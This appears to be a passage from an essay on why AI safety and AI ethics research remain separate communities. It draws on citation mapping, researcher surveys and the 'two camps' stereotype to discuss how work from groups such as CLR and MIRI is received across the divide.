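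A paper may leave out the other field's work because it isn't relevant to the topic, even if the researchers know it well. This is closer to the merit explanation than to isolation. Around a fifth of the disengaged papers are about making systems robust to unusual inputs or attacks, while none of the bridging papers are. Someone who wants a vision system to cope with bad lighting may have no use for research on the rights of data workers.

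Isolation is a better explanation where the two fields' problems overlap. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, what benchmarks measure, and how to stop people from misusing AI. They come closest on human values. Some bridging papers start with a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, and address the ethics question of whose preferences it should learn. The mapping also weakens the complaint that ethics proposals are impractical. Ethics researchers have worked out the mathematics of trade-offs between fairness and accuracy and produced standard documents that describe a model and its training data.

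People who work on these subjects often attribute the separation to a lack of contact. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines. One interviewee, a philosopher or ethicist, said it was not easy to connect people interested in human-centered AI with the experts in it, and thought the fields had the same "mental structure" despite their different methods. But the study recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two communities together, so its participants were unusually likely to want contact. Even there, one governance researcher thought safety predominated because "the safety groups have money and presence".

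### Two camps, and what they imply for one organization

Bristow and colleagues consider the division into two camps a caricature. In the stereotype, a safety researcher fears extinction, treats the problem as technical and believes in effective altruism, while an ethics researcher cares about social harms and dismisses recent progress in AI as hype. Real researchers combine these views in many ways. Some of their disagreements, such as whether companies should release their models openly, don't follow the divide between safety and ethics. Many on both sides want stronger regulation and distrust companies' promises.

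Bristow and colleagues acknowledge real differences. They think the deepest may be over how likely people are to lose control of AI, since much of the argument about urgency and money depends on that. They support their argument with examples but don't estimate how many researchers fit either stereotype. Their account is compatible with the network study, because people can hold varied opinions and still write papers mostly with colleagues from their own field. Even an exaggerated stereotype can affect behavior if readers use it to decide whom to trust.

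CLR fits neither stereotype well. Its subject and its roots in effective altruism put it on the safety side, but its suffering-focused outlook has something in common with giving priority to those who bear the heaviest burdens, which Bristow and colleagues associate with the ethics side. An ethics researcher who thinks of CLR as simply worried about extinction would miss this. The close-knit community that Ahmed and her colleagues described is only one part of AI safety, so researchers whose papers contain safety keywords don't necessarily share its habits.

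Bristow and colleagues recommend separating useful ideas from objectionable ones held by the same people, which also suggests a different way to judge an organization's work. OpenAI made this separation when it built on the emergent misalignment result without taking up CLR's concern about s-risks. Where outsiders can do this easily, an organization's unusual worldview need not stop others from using its research.

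The mapping by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provides a baseline for judging neglect. Ethics researchers ignore most safety papers, so when they ignore one from MIRI, that is very weak evidence of a particular prejudice against MIRI or an unusual fault in the paper. It would be better to compare the paper with university safety papers of similar age and subject. Some topics are also much further from the other field than others. For example, the mapping lists mesa-optimization (learned optimization) among the concerns found mostly in safety research.

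CLR's work on conflict between AI systems might have better prospects. Safety researchers worry that systems that are safe alone may do harm together, and ethics researchers worry that agents built from the same components may share weaknesses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on this subject among the 163 that confront, combine or bridge the two fields, and they recommend more research on it.
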